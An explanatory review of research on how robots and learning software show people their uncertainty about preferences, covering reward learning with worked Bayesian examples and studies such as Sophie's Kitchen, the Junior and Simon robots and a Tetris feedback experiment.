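# Showing people what an AI is still unsure about in their preferences

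## What it means for a machine to be unsure what someone wants

A person can teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by physically guiding it through the motion a few times. Suppose the cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop on the table varies. These examples are good evidence that an upright cup matters to the person, but poor evidence about the laptop. The person may not mind where the coffee passes, or may mind a good deal but have been unable to watch the cup, the obstacles and the laptop all at once. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes how this can lead to a robot that reliably keeps the cup upright but carries it too close to the laptop for comfort.

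In preference learning, also called reward learning, a system infers what a user wants from whatever the user provides. This spares designers from having to write down in advance what every user will want, which they tend to do badly. A cautious driver and a hurried one, for example, want different things from the same self-driving car, and neither could easily put the preference into equations. But a handful of examples leaves gaps in what the system can infer. A language-model assistant that has to write a program from a two-line request must also infer what the user wants from limited information.

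The person usually cannot see where the gaps are in what a system has learned. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, conclude that robots which communicate their learning help people focus their teaching on what is still missing. The support for that conclusion is uneven. Some of the studies behind it found that robots learn faster when they select useful questions than when they ask random ones, so a robot can evidently steer a person's input by choosing what to ask. Those comparisons don't test whether people will fill the gaps once they know where they are. Whether they do depends on targeting, which is how far a person's corrections address what the system has not learned instead of what it has already learned. A correction is any input meant to change what the system has learned or is doing, such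 as a new example, a push, an answer or an instruction.

### Features, weights and belief

A feature is one measurable aspect of behaviour that a person may care about. Merker and colleagues give their coffee-carrying arm four of them: distance from the laptop, height above the table, distance from a person nearby, and how upright the cup is. The software treats a route as a string of positions, measures each feature at each position and adds up the results, so that every route has one total per feature. A weight is a number saying how much, and in which direction, a feature counts. The reward function is the rule that turns totals and weights into a single score:

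reward of a route = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

If a person gives uprightness a weight of 2 and laptop distance a weight of 1, a route with an uprightness total of 5 and a laptop total of 3 scores 13. A second route with the same uprightness total but a laptop total of 1 scores 11. If the person did not care about the laptop, the laptop weight would be 0 and both routes would score 10.

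This linear form cannot express a wish such as "at least thirty centimetres from the laptop, and beyond that I don't care" unless one of the features measures exactly that. Designers can write the features by hand, have the system learn them, or ask a language model to propose them from a description of the task. Most work on the subject assumes that a suitable list of features already exists.

The system does not know the person's true weights, but it can hold a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over the preferences the person might have. For example, *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gave a learner 1,024 candidate sets of weights and a probability for each. Preference uncertainty is the spread of these probabilities across several preferences that still fit what the person has said or done.

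Some learners don't keep a belief. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, point out that the leading method of the time for learning from corrections stored only a single best guess at the weights. After each correction, they write, such a robot "falsely assumes that it completely understands the human's preferences." It may well be wrong about the laptop, but it has no measure of uncertainty to show anyone.

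### One answer, worked through

To learn from a choice, the system needs an assumption about how choices relate to preferences. People do not always pick what suits them best; they slip, or overlook something. The usual assumption is the noisy-choice model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its reward. For two routes A and B:

chance of choosing A = e^(reward of A) ÷ (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

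where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the two rewards affects the result. With equal rewards the chance is 0.5. If A scores 1 higher it is 0.73, at 2 higher it is 0.88, and at 4 higher it is 0.98. Clear differences produce reliable choices and small ones produce something close to a coin toss.

The system then uses Bayes' rule to revise its belief. It multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the observed choice under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the arm's software considers just two hypotheses, that the laptop weight is 1 and that it is 0, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It shows the person the two routes described above, which are equally upright, but one scores 2 higher on laptop distance. The person picks the one farther from the laptop.

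| Hypothesis | Belief before | Chance of this choice | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop weight is 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Laptop weight is 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

One answer has moved the belief from 0.5 to 0.64. A second answer of the same kind would raise it to 0.76 and a third to 0.85. If the person had instead picked the route nearer the laptop, belief in the first hypothesis would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.19, a much larger step, because someone who cares about the laptop would rarely choose that route. Someone indifferent to the laptop picks the farther route half the time, so even if someone who cares about it always picked the farther route, one such answer could not raise the belief above two thirds.

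Suppose the two routes had been equally far from the laptop and had differed only in how upright the cup was. Both hypotheses about the laptop would then give the person's choice the same probability, so the belief would stay at 0.5, even after a hundred careful answers. An answer carries no information whenever the two options agree on the features the person is judging, as Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Asking Smarter Questions*. The same is true of physical corrections. In simulations by Losey and O'Malley, small pushes did not change the laptop feature at all when the laptop was too far from the arm's path, so the robot could learn nothing about it.

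A correction can also change more than the person intended. In another example from Losey and O'Malley, a person pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table, and the arm ends up farther from both. A robot that keeps only a best guess will avoid the table from then on, even though the person may have been happy for the coffee to cross it.

The value of a correction depends on which preference it addresses. Some systems choose what to ask by computing how much the answer to each possible question is expected to reduce their uncertainty, a quantity known as information gain. When the person chooses what to correct, they need some idea of what the system has not yet learned.

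### Indifference, inattention and missing facts

The variation in laptop distance at the start of this section had two possible explanations. The person may be indifferent to the feature, in which case its true weight is about 0. Or the feature may be underspecified, meaning that it matters to the person but their teaching so far gives little information about it. People underspecify features because they cannot attend to everything, because some motions are awkward to demonstrate, or because the practice set-up never made the feature relevant, as when an obstacle always stands at the edge of the workspace.

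Merker and colleagues show in *Robots That Know What to Ask* why demonstrations alone cannot reveal whether a person doesn't care about a feature or wasn't paying attention to it. They add a number to the noisy-choice model for how much attention the person paid to each feature, and multiply the feature's weight by it. If the laptop feature has a weight of 1 but gets zero attention, the product is 0, just as it is with a weight of 0 and full attention. The model predicts identical behaviour in both cases, so more examples of the same kind will not tell them apart.

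The usual learning rule assumes that people attend equally to every feature, so when someone overlooks a feature, the software can become confident that they don't care about it. Under the two hypotheses above, suppose a person who cares about the laptop is concentrating on the cup. They choose ten times between a route nearer the laptop and one farther away, and by chance pick each five times. Under the standard noisy-choice model, the software's probability that the laptop matters falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, so it is nearly certain that the person is indifferent. An honest report of its uncertainty would then leave out the laptop. Catching such errors requires a separate check of which features the teaching covered, for instance by measuring how widely each one varied across the demonstrations.

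Uncertainty about what someone wants is different from uncertainty about facts. A robot may not be able to tell from a camera image whether the dark shape on the table is a laptop or a tray, but a second look can settle that. It has to learn from the owner whether to keep coffee away from laptops, and the owner may not have decided. Losey and O'Malley's model allows for this by letting preferences shift a little between corrections. An observer may find the two kinds of uncertainty hard to tell apart, since a robot arm might slow down near the dark shape for either reason.

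### Questions, hedged actions and displays

A system can show its uncertainty about a person's preferences in three main ways. First, it can ask questions. Cakmak and Thomaz, in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, distinguish label queries (is this example right?), demonstration queries (how would you do it from here?) and feature queries (does this aspect matter?). Two other kinds are the preference query, which shows two or more behaviours and asks which the person prefers, and the clarifying question, which asks in words what the person wants, before or during a task. Second, the system can hedge, by choosing an action that is acceptable under several possible preferences or by acting slowly or reversibly. Third, it can display its estimate of what the person wants through a gesture, a glance, a sentence or a picture on a screen.

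Habibian and colleagues instead distinguish implicit communication, in which the person infers what the robot has and hasn't learned from its questions and behaviour, from explicit communication, in which the designer adds a signal to show this. Implicit signals require little extra effort, but they can be read in several ways. For example, a robot arm that has wrongly learned that the person wants it to avoid the table will steer around it. So will the cautious robot that Losey and O'Malley propose, which avoids the table because it is unsure. The two motions may look the same to the person, even though only the second reflects uncertainty.

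### Four links between a signal and better learning

A signal of uncertainty improves what the system learns only if four things happen: the system's uncertainty is correct, the person notices and understands the signal, the person changes their correction in response, and the system uses the change. A failure at any step can cancel the benefit of the others. If each step succeeded four times out of five, independently of the rest, all four would succeed only about two times in five.

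A system can underestimate its own uncertainty, as it did after the ten choices above, or overestimate it. Merker and colleagues found that overestimating it also does harm in their simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*. Their method discards what the software has inferred about any feature that it diagnoses as underspecified. When it wrongly diagnosed a feature that the demonstrations had taught well, the learner lost a good estimate and performed worse until later answers made up for the loss.

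People misunderstand a robot's signals more often than designers might expect. Huang and colleagues had a robot look towards the place where it predicted that its teacher would put an object. Of the 17 people who taught it, nine worked out that the gaze had to do with what the robot had learned. The rest thought that it was watching the object or nodding. Only the nine shifted their examples towards the rule that the robot found harder to learn, and the robot's performance improved only with them. The sample was small and made up of students, and the researchers advise reading the results as trends. Still, the split fits the idea of a chain in which people have to understand the signal before their teaching, and then the robot's performance, can change. In a nine-person pilot study in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, five of the seven people who saw a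 robot's gestures did not recognise them as questions about particular examples.

A person may understand the signal and still not know how to respond, or not want to. When the robot arm used by Merker and colleagues told people that it was uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, some demonstrated keeping as far away as possible. Others took it as a request to show a sensible working distance, and moved closer than they had before. Both groups addressed the right feature, but their demonstrations conflicted. Other people like to keep control of the lesson. One participant in the pilot by Chao and colleagues spoke of wanting to "disobey" the robot's requests.

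Whether this feedback helps also depends on the learning rule. In the study by Merker and colleagues, people who were told which feature was uncertain concentrated on it and relaxed a little on the others. A rule that assumes equal attention to every feature treats that relaxation as evidence about the other features. The new demonstrations made the learned reward function slightly worse under such a rule, but improved it under a rule that accounted for the instruction. In other cases, no adjustment to the rule would help. Huang and colleagues tested a simulated learner that lacked one of the features needed for its task. Its feedback led people to give it more examples, which it could not use.

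### How researchers measure targeting

The most direct measure of targeting is the share of corrections that concern what the machine has not yet learned. Huang and colleagues could calculate this share because their task had two sorting rules and each object fell under one of them. Most tasks do not divide so neatly, and studies more often report a proxy.

One stand-in is the share of uninformative examples, which Chao and colleagues define as examples that leave the robot's set of best-fitting hypotheses unchanged. Their robot was learning concepts built from coloured paper shapes. In a simplified version of the task, a teacher has "red" in mind and presents a small red circle as an instance and a small green circle as a non-instance. Four hypotheses remain: "red", "red and small", "red and circular", and "red, small and circular". A large green square, presented as another non-instance,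 is uninformative because all four hypotheses already exclude it. A large red circle, presented as an instance, removes the two hypotheses that require a small object. In preference learning, the pair of routes equally far from the laptop is the counterpart of an uninformative example.

The number of uninformative examples a robot receives depends on when people stop teaching. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, found that people gave roughly as many uninformative examples when the robot asked questions as when it didn't, even though it learned more accurately when it asked. In the sessions with questions, people kept teaching after the robot had finished learning, when more examples could add nothing.

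Reward recovery measures how well behaviour chosen by the learned reward function scores on the true one. Merker and colleagues take the 20 test routes that the learned function ranks highest, average their true reward and scale that average by the range of true rewards in the test set. Losey and O'Malley report two related measures. Estimate error is the distance between the learned weights and the true ones, and regret is the reward lost by acting on the learned weights instead of the true ones. Habibian and colleagues note that weights close to the true ones do not guarantee that the robot performs the task correctly.

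All of these measures require a known true preference, which researchers usually supply in laboratory studies. Merker and colleagues told their participants to keep the mug upright, low, and away from electronics and people. The score therefore measures how well people conveyed an assigned preference, which may be easier than conveying one of their own that they have never put into words. Reward recovery can also be high without any targeting. In one simulated case, the demonstrations ignored height above the table, yet the robot scored well from the start, probably because routes that did well on the other three features tended to be acceptable on height too.

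A mental model is what the person believes the system has and has not learned. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they compare the person's estimates with the system's actual performance. Cakmak and colleagues asked people what percentage of future objects the robot would identify correctly, then compared the answer with its actual accuracy. Huang and colleagues scored each sorting rule separately, subtracting the robot's actual performance on the rule from the person's rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how well the robot grasped it. A positive result means the person overrates the robot and is likely to stop teaching too soon. The separate scores matter for targeting because a person can be right about overall accuracy but wrong about which rule the robot is weakest on.

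A signal can also add to its user's workload. Studies commonly measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental and physical demands, the time pressure, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Habibian and colleagues cite evidence that denser feedback can improve people's awareness of what a robot is doing while adding to their mental effort, so a signal may pass all four links and still be too much work for its user. A lower composite score may reflect only a drop in physical effort, since answering a question takes less muscle than guiding a robot arm by hand.

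## A simulated learner that looks around before it acts

A pupil who glances between tools before picking one up shows the teacher what is unclear. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) proposed that a machine could use gaze and hesitation in the same way, drawing on early childhood research. Thomaz later tested this in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game whose players teach an animated character to bake a cake. The game logs every action and every message from the player, so researchers can check whether players help when the software is unsure what to do.

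### Teaching by reward

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray to work with. The character can turn left or right, pick something up, put it down, or use one object on another. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), which has the same title as the earlier paper, lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and send Sophie back to the start.

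The software begins with no recipe and learns by reinforcement: it tries actions, receives rewards and comes to prefer the actions that led to good ones. A reward here is a number between −1 and 1, which the player sends by dragging the mouse up or down. The game adds a few of its own, including −1 for a disaster. For each action in each situation the software stores a value, and it revises that value after every step:

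new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × value of the best next action − old value)

If an action starts at 0 and the player gives it the full reward of 1, its value rises to about 0.3, and a second reward of 1 raises it to about 0.5. The term with 0.75 passes value backwards, so an action that only leads to a good position also gains value. This takes many attempts, and for a long time Sophie's behaviour looks close to random.

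In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train Sophie in a laboratory and paid them $5 to $10 depending on how well the character could then bake alone. All but one succeeded. Players were told that they could only send feedback, not tell Sophie what to do, although they could click on an object to show what the feedback was about.

Many players gave directions anyway. To detect this, the researchers looked for positive rewards given to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf. Leaving either object there is never a step towards making a cake, so such a reward makes sense only as a request to pick the object up. Fifteen of the 18 players gave at least one such reward. The software could not interpret these rewards as requests and credited every reward to whatever Sophie had just done, so a player who rewarded the bowl to ask for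 it may have reinforced an irrelevant turn towards the shelf.

Players also changed how they taught as they worked out how Sophie learned. The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of the session, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline as the novelty faded. In interviews, players said they had realised that their rewards were helping, even when nothing happened straight away. Many stopped giving object-specific rewards because these "did not seem to be working", and they were right, since the software treated them like any other reward. This is good evidence that people form a mental model of a learner from its behaviour and teach accordingly. The evidence for why they made each change is weaker because it relies on what players said afterwards.

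Thomaz then gave players a way to guide Sophie, which they had been trying to improvise. In the new version, right-clicking an object told Sophie to attend to it, and the software chose its next action at random from those that involved the object. Ordinary players who could give this guidance needed 368 actions on average to teach the task, compared with 816 for players who couldn't, and their agents failed less often while learning. The next experiment tested whether Sophie could show people when to give guidance.

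### One second for each option

The gaze version adds a visible step before each action:

1. The software finds the action with the highest value in the current situation and makes a shortlist of all the actions whose values lie within a set margin of it.
2. Sophie turns to the object that each shortlisted action involves and looks at it for one second. An action that involves no object gets no look.
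3. If the player clicks on an object during this time, the software picks at random among the actions that involve it. Otherwise it chooses for itself, favouring actions with higher values.
4. Sophie acts, the player has a moment to send a reward, and the software updates the action's value.

Suppose Sophie faces the shelf and the software rates picking up the flour, the eggs and the spoon about equally. Sophie looks at each in turn, which takes three seconds, and the player can use that time to click on the flour. If the software rates picking up the flour well above the rest, Sophie looks at it for a second and takes it. As the software learns, the shortlists shrink and Sophie speeds up, so the pace of the session also gives the player some idea of the software's progress.

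The length of the shortlist is a rough measure of uncertainty. The software stores only a value for each action, with no representation of what the player might want, and values can tie for different reasons. They tie at the start because the software hasn't learned anything yet, and they can tie later because two actions are equally good, as when either the flour or the eggs could go into the bowl first. Sophie looks around in both cases, though only in the first is the player's help needed. A single misplaced reward can cause the opposite error by putting a poor action well ahead of its rivals. Sophie will then glance at one object and act, appearing confident.

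### When players gave guidance

Thomaz put the game on the web and collected data from more than 75 people. To test the effect of gaze, Thomaz compared two groups, which together had 53 players, as inferred from the reported statistics. Both groups could send rewards and guidance, but only one saw Sophie look around. Thomaz counted uncertainty as low when the shortlist held three actions or fewer and as high when it held three or more, up to the maximum of five. With gaze, 48% of players' guidance came when uncertainty was high, compared with 36% without it. The share that came when uncertainty was low was 79% with gaze and 85% without.

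These percentages add up to more than 100 because a shortlist of exactly three counts as both high and low. Subtracting the overlap gives a clearer picture:

| Actions on the shortlist when guidance came | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 64% | 52% |
| Three | 21% | 27% |
| Four or five | 15% | 21% |

Gaze shifted about an eighth of the guidance away from moments when the software had one or two options left, but just over half still came at those moments. Both differences Thomaz tested are statistically significant on a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-sided test, the rise at high uncertainty would narrowly miss the conventional threshold.

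MacQuarrie (2012), summarising the 2008 journal article on these experiments, writes that players gave Sophie more guidance when the character was uncertain than when it was sure. The thesis figures point in the same direction, but they are shares of each player's guidance, which can rise without any increase in the number of messages. The share given at high uncertainty would also differ between the two groups if Sophie spent more of the session undecided in one than in the other, even if players responded to each moment in the same way.

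The experiment also cannot separate players who understood Sophie's gaze from players who had longer to respond. In the gaze group, players had one second to click for each object Sophie looked at, whereas the other group always had the same amount of time before each action. A player who ignored her gaze and clicked whenever there was time would therefore also have sent more guidance when she was uncertain. Thomaz intended the delay to have some of this effect, and notes that players without gaze still had ample opportunity to help. The distinction may not matter to a designer who only wants help to arrive at the right time.

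The comparison also doesn't show that better-timed guidance made Sophie a better cook. Thomaz concludes in the thesis abstract that transparency "positively impacts the learning process", but for the gaze experiment she reports only when people gave guidance, and doesn't compare how quickly or how well the two groups' agents learned. It is reasonable to expect some benefit, since guidance had helped in the earlier experiment and a click narrows Sophie's options more when she is considering five actions than when she is considering one. But a short glance also encourages the player to leave Sophie alone, which is a problem if the software has settled on the wrong action.

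The experimenters had decided that Sophie should bake a cake and what counted as having baked one, so the players weren't expressing their own preferences either. The game shows where people direct their help when they know the right answer and the learner doesn't.

### Looking up when something is wrong

Gaze can also help people catch a machine's factual mistakes. In another experiment in the thesis, people taught Leonardo, a humanoid robot with an expressive face, the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of the 18 people whose sessions Thomaz analysed, the robot looked where they pointed, shrugged when it could not parse a phrase and nodded at appropriate moments. For the other half, it did only what the task required. People who saw the cues asked the robot to prove that it knew a button 1.4 times on average, compared with 6.9 times for those who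 did not. If someone meant to name the blue button but saw the robot looking at the red one, they would quickly point to the red one and name that instead. In sessions with at least two errors, the task took 112 seconds with the cues and 293 without. The robot produced all the cues together, so the experiment does not show how much of this was due to gaze.

In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Cakmak tested the effect of gaze alone, using Junior, a robot about ten inches high that learns what happens when it pokes or grasps things. Fourteen people placed objects in front of it. Junior could not act when an object was too near, too far away or off to one side, and for half of the participants it then tilted its head up towards the person's face and back down. This gesture signals a physical problem rather than uncertainty about a goal, and the remedy is always to move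 the object.

All the people in the gaze group noticed the movement and responded suitably, although none could say exactly what had caused it. They thought that Junior was confused or couldn't see the object. In the other group, people sat waiting for the robot to do something, and two had to ask the experimenter for help. Understanding mattered much more when Huang and colleagues had people teach a robot by demonstration. Only those who worked out what the gaze meant changed their examples. The difference is probably that there was only one useful thing to do with Junior, so a vague sense that something was wrong was enough, whereas a teacher choosing among several corrections needs to know what the signal refers to.

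The timing results for Junior are weak. People took an average of 11.7 seconds to recover from an error with gaze and 13.6 seconds without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers removed one outlying participant from the gaze group, its average fell to 5.9 seconds and the difference became statistically significant. The analysis counted each recovery separately, and the reported statistics imply that this participant supplied 23 of the 97 recoveries. The researchers attribute the participant's slow times to distractions and the number of errors in that session, and say the result needs confirming.

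### Gaze that carries no information

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, 2014) included a learner that looked around without its gaze meaning anything. The researchers asked 59 people with little or no experience of robots to show a full-size humanoid eight everyday actions, such as wiping a window or hanging up a phone. The robot's gaze followed the object or anticipated where it would end up, wandered at random among relevant places, or stayed fixed.

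People slowed down for both the robot with the attentive gaze and the one with the random gaze. Their first demonstrations lasted 9.0 and 8.9 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for the robot with the fixed stare. The researchers found no significant difference between attentive and random gaze on any measure of movement they compared. They suggest that random gaze opens a channel of communication even though it does not signal understanding. Some of the change in how people teach may therefore be a response to a learner that seems alive and present, whatever it is looking at. A version of Sophie that paused for the same length of time but looked at arbitrary objects would have tested this in the kitchen.

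The robot's response to each demonstration had a clearer effect. Sometimes it copied the path of the person's movement, and sometimes it moved the object straight to the end point. People gave an average of 1.6 demonstrations per action when it copied the path and 2.6 when it took the direct route. The average was highest, at 3.0, when the robot took the direct route for actions such as wiping, where the movement itself matters. The tutors could see what was missing and tried again, but more demonstrations could not help because Vollmer and colleagues had fixed the robot's response to each action in advance. The study therefore measures how feedback changes teaching, but not whether those changes help a robot learn.

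### More feedback without better play

A later experiment with a different game measured how an uncertainty signal affected performance. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train software to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The software learned to predict which key a person would press and chose the move with the best prediction. One group saw only the game. A second also saw a bar chart of the software's uncertainty about each move, and a third saw a chart of how many lines it had cleared in each game.

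People who saw the uncertainty chart gave nearly five times as much feedback (390% more) as those who saw only the game. Their agents cleared an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 926 when people saw only the game and 1,242 when they saw the performance chart. Scores varied so widely within each group that none of the differences in lines cleared is statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the extra feedback helped, though it does not establish that the uncertainty chart did harm.

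A possible explanation is that the software measured uncertainty by how far the current board was from the most similar boards on which it had already received feedback. Any key press would therefore lower the bar for boards of that kind, whether or not the advice was useful. Li and colleagues suspect that people began to focus on lowering the bar instead of improving the game. This group spread its feedback over a much wider range of positions, including many with the pieces piled high in the middle, where Li and colleagues judged that advice would do little to improve play. Those in the group who kept to a narrower range ended up with better players.

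## A robot whose questions were misread

A robot asking about one example out of hundreds has to communicate much more than Junior did by tilting its head. Chao and colleagues tried to do this with gestures alone in their 2010 pilot study of Simon, a humanoid robot with an expressive head and ears that light up in different colours. Most people who saw Simon's questions did not recognise them. They taught more slowly than people whose robot asked nothing, and perhaps less accurately.

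### Teaching Simon to recognise a house

Twenty-four paper cutouts lay on the table between Simon and the teacher, one for every combination of four colours, three shapes and two sizes. The teacher placed one cutout above another and told Simon whether the pair was an example of a symbol. A house was a red triangle above a square of the same size, a snowman was a small circle above a large one, a person was a circle above a square, and a rainbow was any two cutouts of different colours. The cutouts can make 552 pairs if swapping top and bottom counts as a different pair. Eight of these are houses, and about three-quarters are rainbows.

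Teachers could also test Simon by asking "is this a house?" They taught each symbol until they thought Simon had learned it or stopped improving. The researchers supplied the definitions, so the teachers weren't teaching their own preferences. But Simon faced much the same problem as the coffee-carrying arm, because a few examples leave it unclear which attributes matter.

Simon's software kept all the hypotheses that agreed with the most examples so far. It chose questions using a method called query by committee. Each hypothesis voted +1 if it counted a possible pair as an example of the symbol and −1 if it did not, and the software picked a pair whose average vote was closest to zero. In the simplified lesson about "red" described earlier, four hypotheses survived the first two examples: "red", "red and small", "red and circular", and "red, small and circular". They would vote on three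 possible next examples as follows.

| Possible next example | Votes for | Votes against | Average vote | Hypotheses left, on average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Large red square | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.81 bits |
| Large green square | 0 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 0 bits |

The last two columns assume that the four hypotheses are equally likely. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Asking about the large red circle rules out two of the four hypotheses whatever the teacher says. A "yes" to the large red square would leave only one hypothesis, but three of the four predict a "no", which would rule out only one.

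### One question in three signals

Simon could not yet speak or pick up the cutouts, so it had to ask the teacher to set up the pair it had chosen. To keep this simple, it only asked for pairs that differed by one cutout from the pair already on the table. It pointed at the cutout to replace, looked towards one of six groups of cutouts sorted by shape and size, and lit its ears in the colour it needed. Pointing at the lower cutout and looking at the small circles with red ears meant "Can we put the small red circle here?"

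A teacher had to combine all three signals to understand the question. Someone who followed Simon's gaze but ignored its ears would still have had up to four colours to choose from. Simon also blinked its ears when it was ready for another example.

Simon had a separate signal for doubt, a shrug. When a teacher tested it, Simon nodded or shook its head according to the committee's majority vote, and also shrugged unless the vote was unanimous. If the vote was tied, it only shrugged. The researchers told people that Simon might try to communicate about their examples, but didn't tell them which gestures to expect.

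### Results from nine people

Seven people taught the version of Simon that made these signals. Two others taught a version that asked nothing and answered tests only with a nod or a shake of the head. Five of the seven misread the questions. Some thought Simon was pointing out a relevant shape, or that red ears meant it was angry. They did understand the shrug and gather that Simon needed more examples, so they knew it was unsure, but not what it was unsure about.

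| Group | People | Accuracy | Teaching time | Uninformative examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 93.75% | 20.33 minutes | 12.19% (one person) |
| Saw no signals | 2 | 79.52% | 24.56 minutes | 15.63% |
| Misread the questions | 5 | 70.76% | 31.94 minutes | 29.67% |

Accuracy here combines the share of accepted pairs that were correct with the share of correct pairs that Simon accepted. Chao and colleagues report two different figures for the two people who saw no signals. Their table lists 79.52%, but in their text these two people and the five who misread the questions averaged 70.76%. If the table is right, the people who misread the questions scored about nine points lower than those who saw no signals, but if the text is right, there may have been no gap. The difference in teaching time does not depend on which figure is correct.

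Nine people are too few to establish an effect, and Chao and colleagues say that none of their results is statistically significant. They also divided the seven people who saw the signals into two groups afterwards, according to who had understood them. People who can work out what an unfamiliar gesture means might have taught well anyway. The pilot was designed to compare everyone who saw the signals with everyone who did not, and on that comparison the signals brought no benefit. Averaging the table's figures over all seven gives an accuracy of 77% in about 29 minutes with signals, compared with 80% in about 25 minutes without them.

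One participant recognised the robot's questions only while teaching his third symbol. He taught that symbol and the fourth perfectly, after averaging 75% on the first two. This 75% is inferred from the 93.75% average for the two people who understood the questions, since the other person taught all four symbols perfectly. Practice may account for some of his improvement.

### Who keeps track

Chao and colleagues suggest that the misread questions did harm by changing who kept track of the lesson. To teach Simon efficiently, a person has to remember which combinations they have already shown. The two people who saw no signals kept track themselves and worked through the attributes systematically, though people who taught this way remarked on how much mental work it was. The five who misread the questions may have thought Simon was keeping track for them. When it shrugged at a test, they gave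 it more examples, but seemingly at random and often ones it could already classify.

This fits the share of uninformative examples, which was almost twice as high among those who misread the questions as among those who saw none. But lesson length could also explain the difference. The lessons of those who misread the questions averaged 66 steps, compared with 58 for the other four people, and examples late in a lesson are more likely to be redundant. Trying to work out what the gestures meant may also have distracted people from planning. The pilot has no measure that would separate these explanations.

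People also misjudged how well Simon had learned, except for the man who answered its questions from the start. The others' estimates of how well Simon had learned a symbol did not correlate with how well it actually had. Some described a symbol as "50% complete" when Simon had learned it perfectly.

### Putting the question in words

In their next experiment, Cakmak and colleagues kept Simon's way of choosing examples but gave the robot a voice. It now said, for example, "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" while looking at the large circles and turning its ears pink. Before the first session with questions, the researchers also explained that Simon could request examples and that people were free to refuse, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from speech and how much from the explanation.

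Twenty-four people each taught the robot Simon four concepts, each defined by three of six attributes. In one session Simon asked no questions. In the others it asked after every example, only when it was no longer learning much from the teacher's examples, or only when the teacher said "do you have any questions?" The control rating runs from 1 (the teacher had complete control of the lesson) to 7 (Simon had complete control). *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, a doctoral thesis (Cakmak, 2012), gives the full results.

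| When Simon asked | Accuracy | People who taught the exact concept | Control rating | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 77.81% | 6 of 24 | 2.50 | – |
| After every example | 100% | 24 of 24 | 4.46 | 79% |
| When examples stopped helping | 98.61% | 23 of 24 | 3.25 | 69% |
| When the teacher invited it | 97.50% | 20 of 24 | 3.25 | 66% |

The session without questions always came first, and each way of asking was always paired with the same concept. Practice or an easier concept could therefore explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it, since only a quarter of the 24 teachers conveyed the exact concept without questions and at least 20 did so in every session with them.

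The questions also changed how people judged Simon's progress. When Simon asked none, people thought it would identify 88% of future objects correctly, about ten points more than its actual score. People who were asked questions underrated it by four to six points. Underrating a learner is the safer mistake, since it leads only to some extra teaching.

They also said they had a clearer idea of what Simon knew and still had to learn when it asked questions, rating this 5.1 to 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.1 when it didn't. One said that the questions made it "easy to know what he knows and doesn't know." (*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) reports a similar effect for preference queries that a robot chose in order to make this clear.) But a teacher can answer a request as specific as Simon's without any such idea, because they only have to swap the piece and say yes or no. Good answers are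 therefore weak evidence that people know what the robot still has to learn.

### Losing control of the lesson

Both people who understood Simon's gestures in the pilot wanted more control over the lesson. The man who answered the questions from the start was glad Simon could work out what it needed to know. But when the questions stopped, he became sceptical, ran many tests and added examples in case Simon had missed something. About an eighth of his examples taught it nothing new. The other man thought changing one piece at a time was inefficient, and said he sometimes "gave in" to the robot out of "pity".

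In principle, he was right about the inefficiency. Suppose a concept depends on *r* of *n* attributes. A teacher who knows the concept can begin with two positive examples that differ in every attribute that doesn't matter, which rules out all of those attributes at once. The teacher then needs one negative example for each attribute that does matter, for a total of *r* + 2. A learner doesn't know which attributes matter and has to check them one at a time, so it needs *n* + 1 examples, according to Cakmak. For the concepts in the 24-person experiment, an ideal teacher needs five examples and a learner that asks good questions needs seven.

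Ordinary teachers fell far short of the ideal. The six who taught the exact concept without questions needed 10.7 examples on average, compared with 8.3 when Simon asked after every example. Handing control to Simon therefore made the lesson more efficient for most people, though a few might have done better on their own.

When Simon made a request after every example, some people liked that they "didn't have to think", but one felt "unnecessary" and another "lost track of what I was trying to teach". The last remark supports the idea that people stop keeping track when a robot seems to be doing so. This time, though, Simon really was keeping track and people could understand its requests, so the lesson did not suffer.

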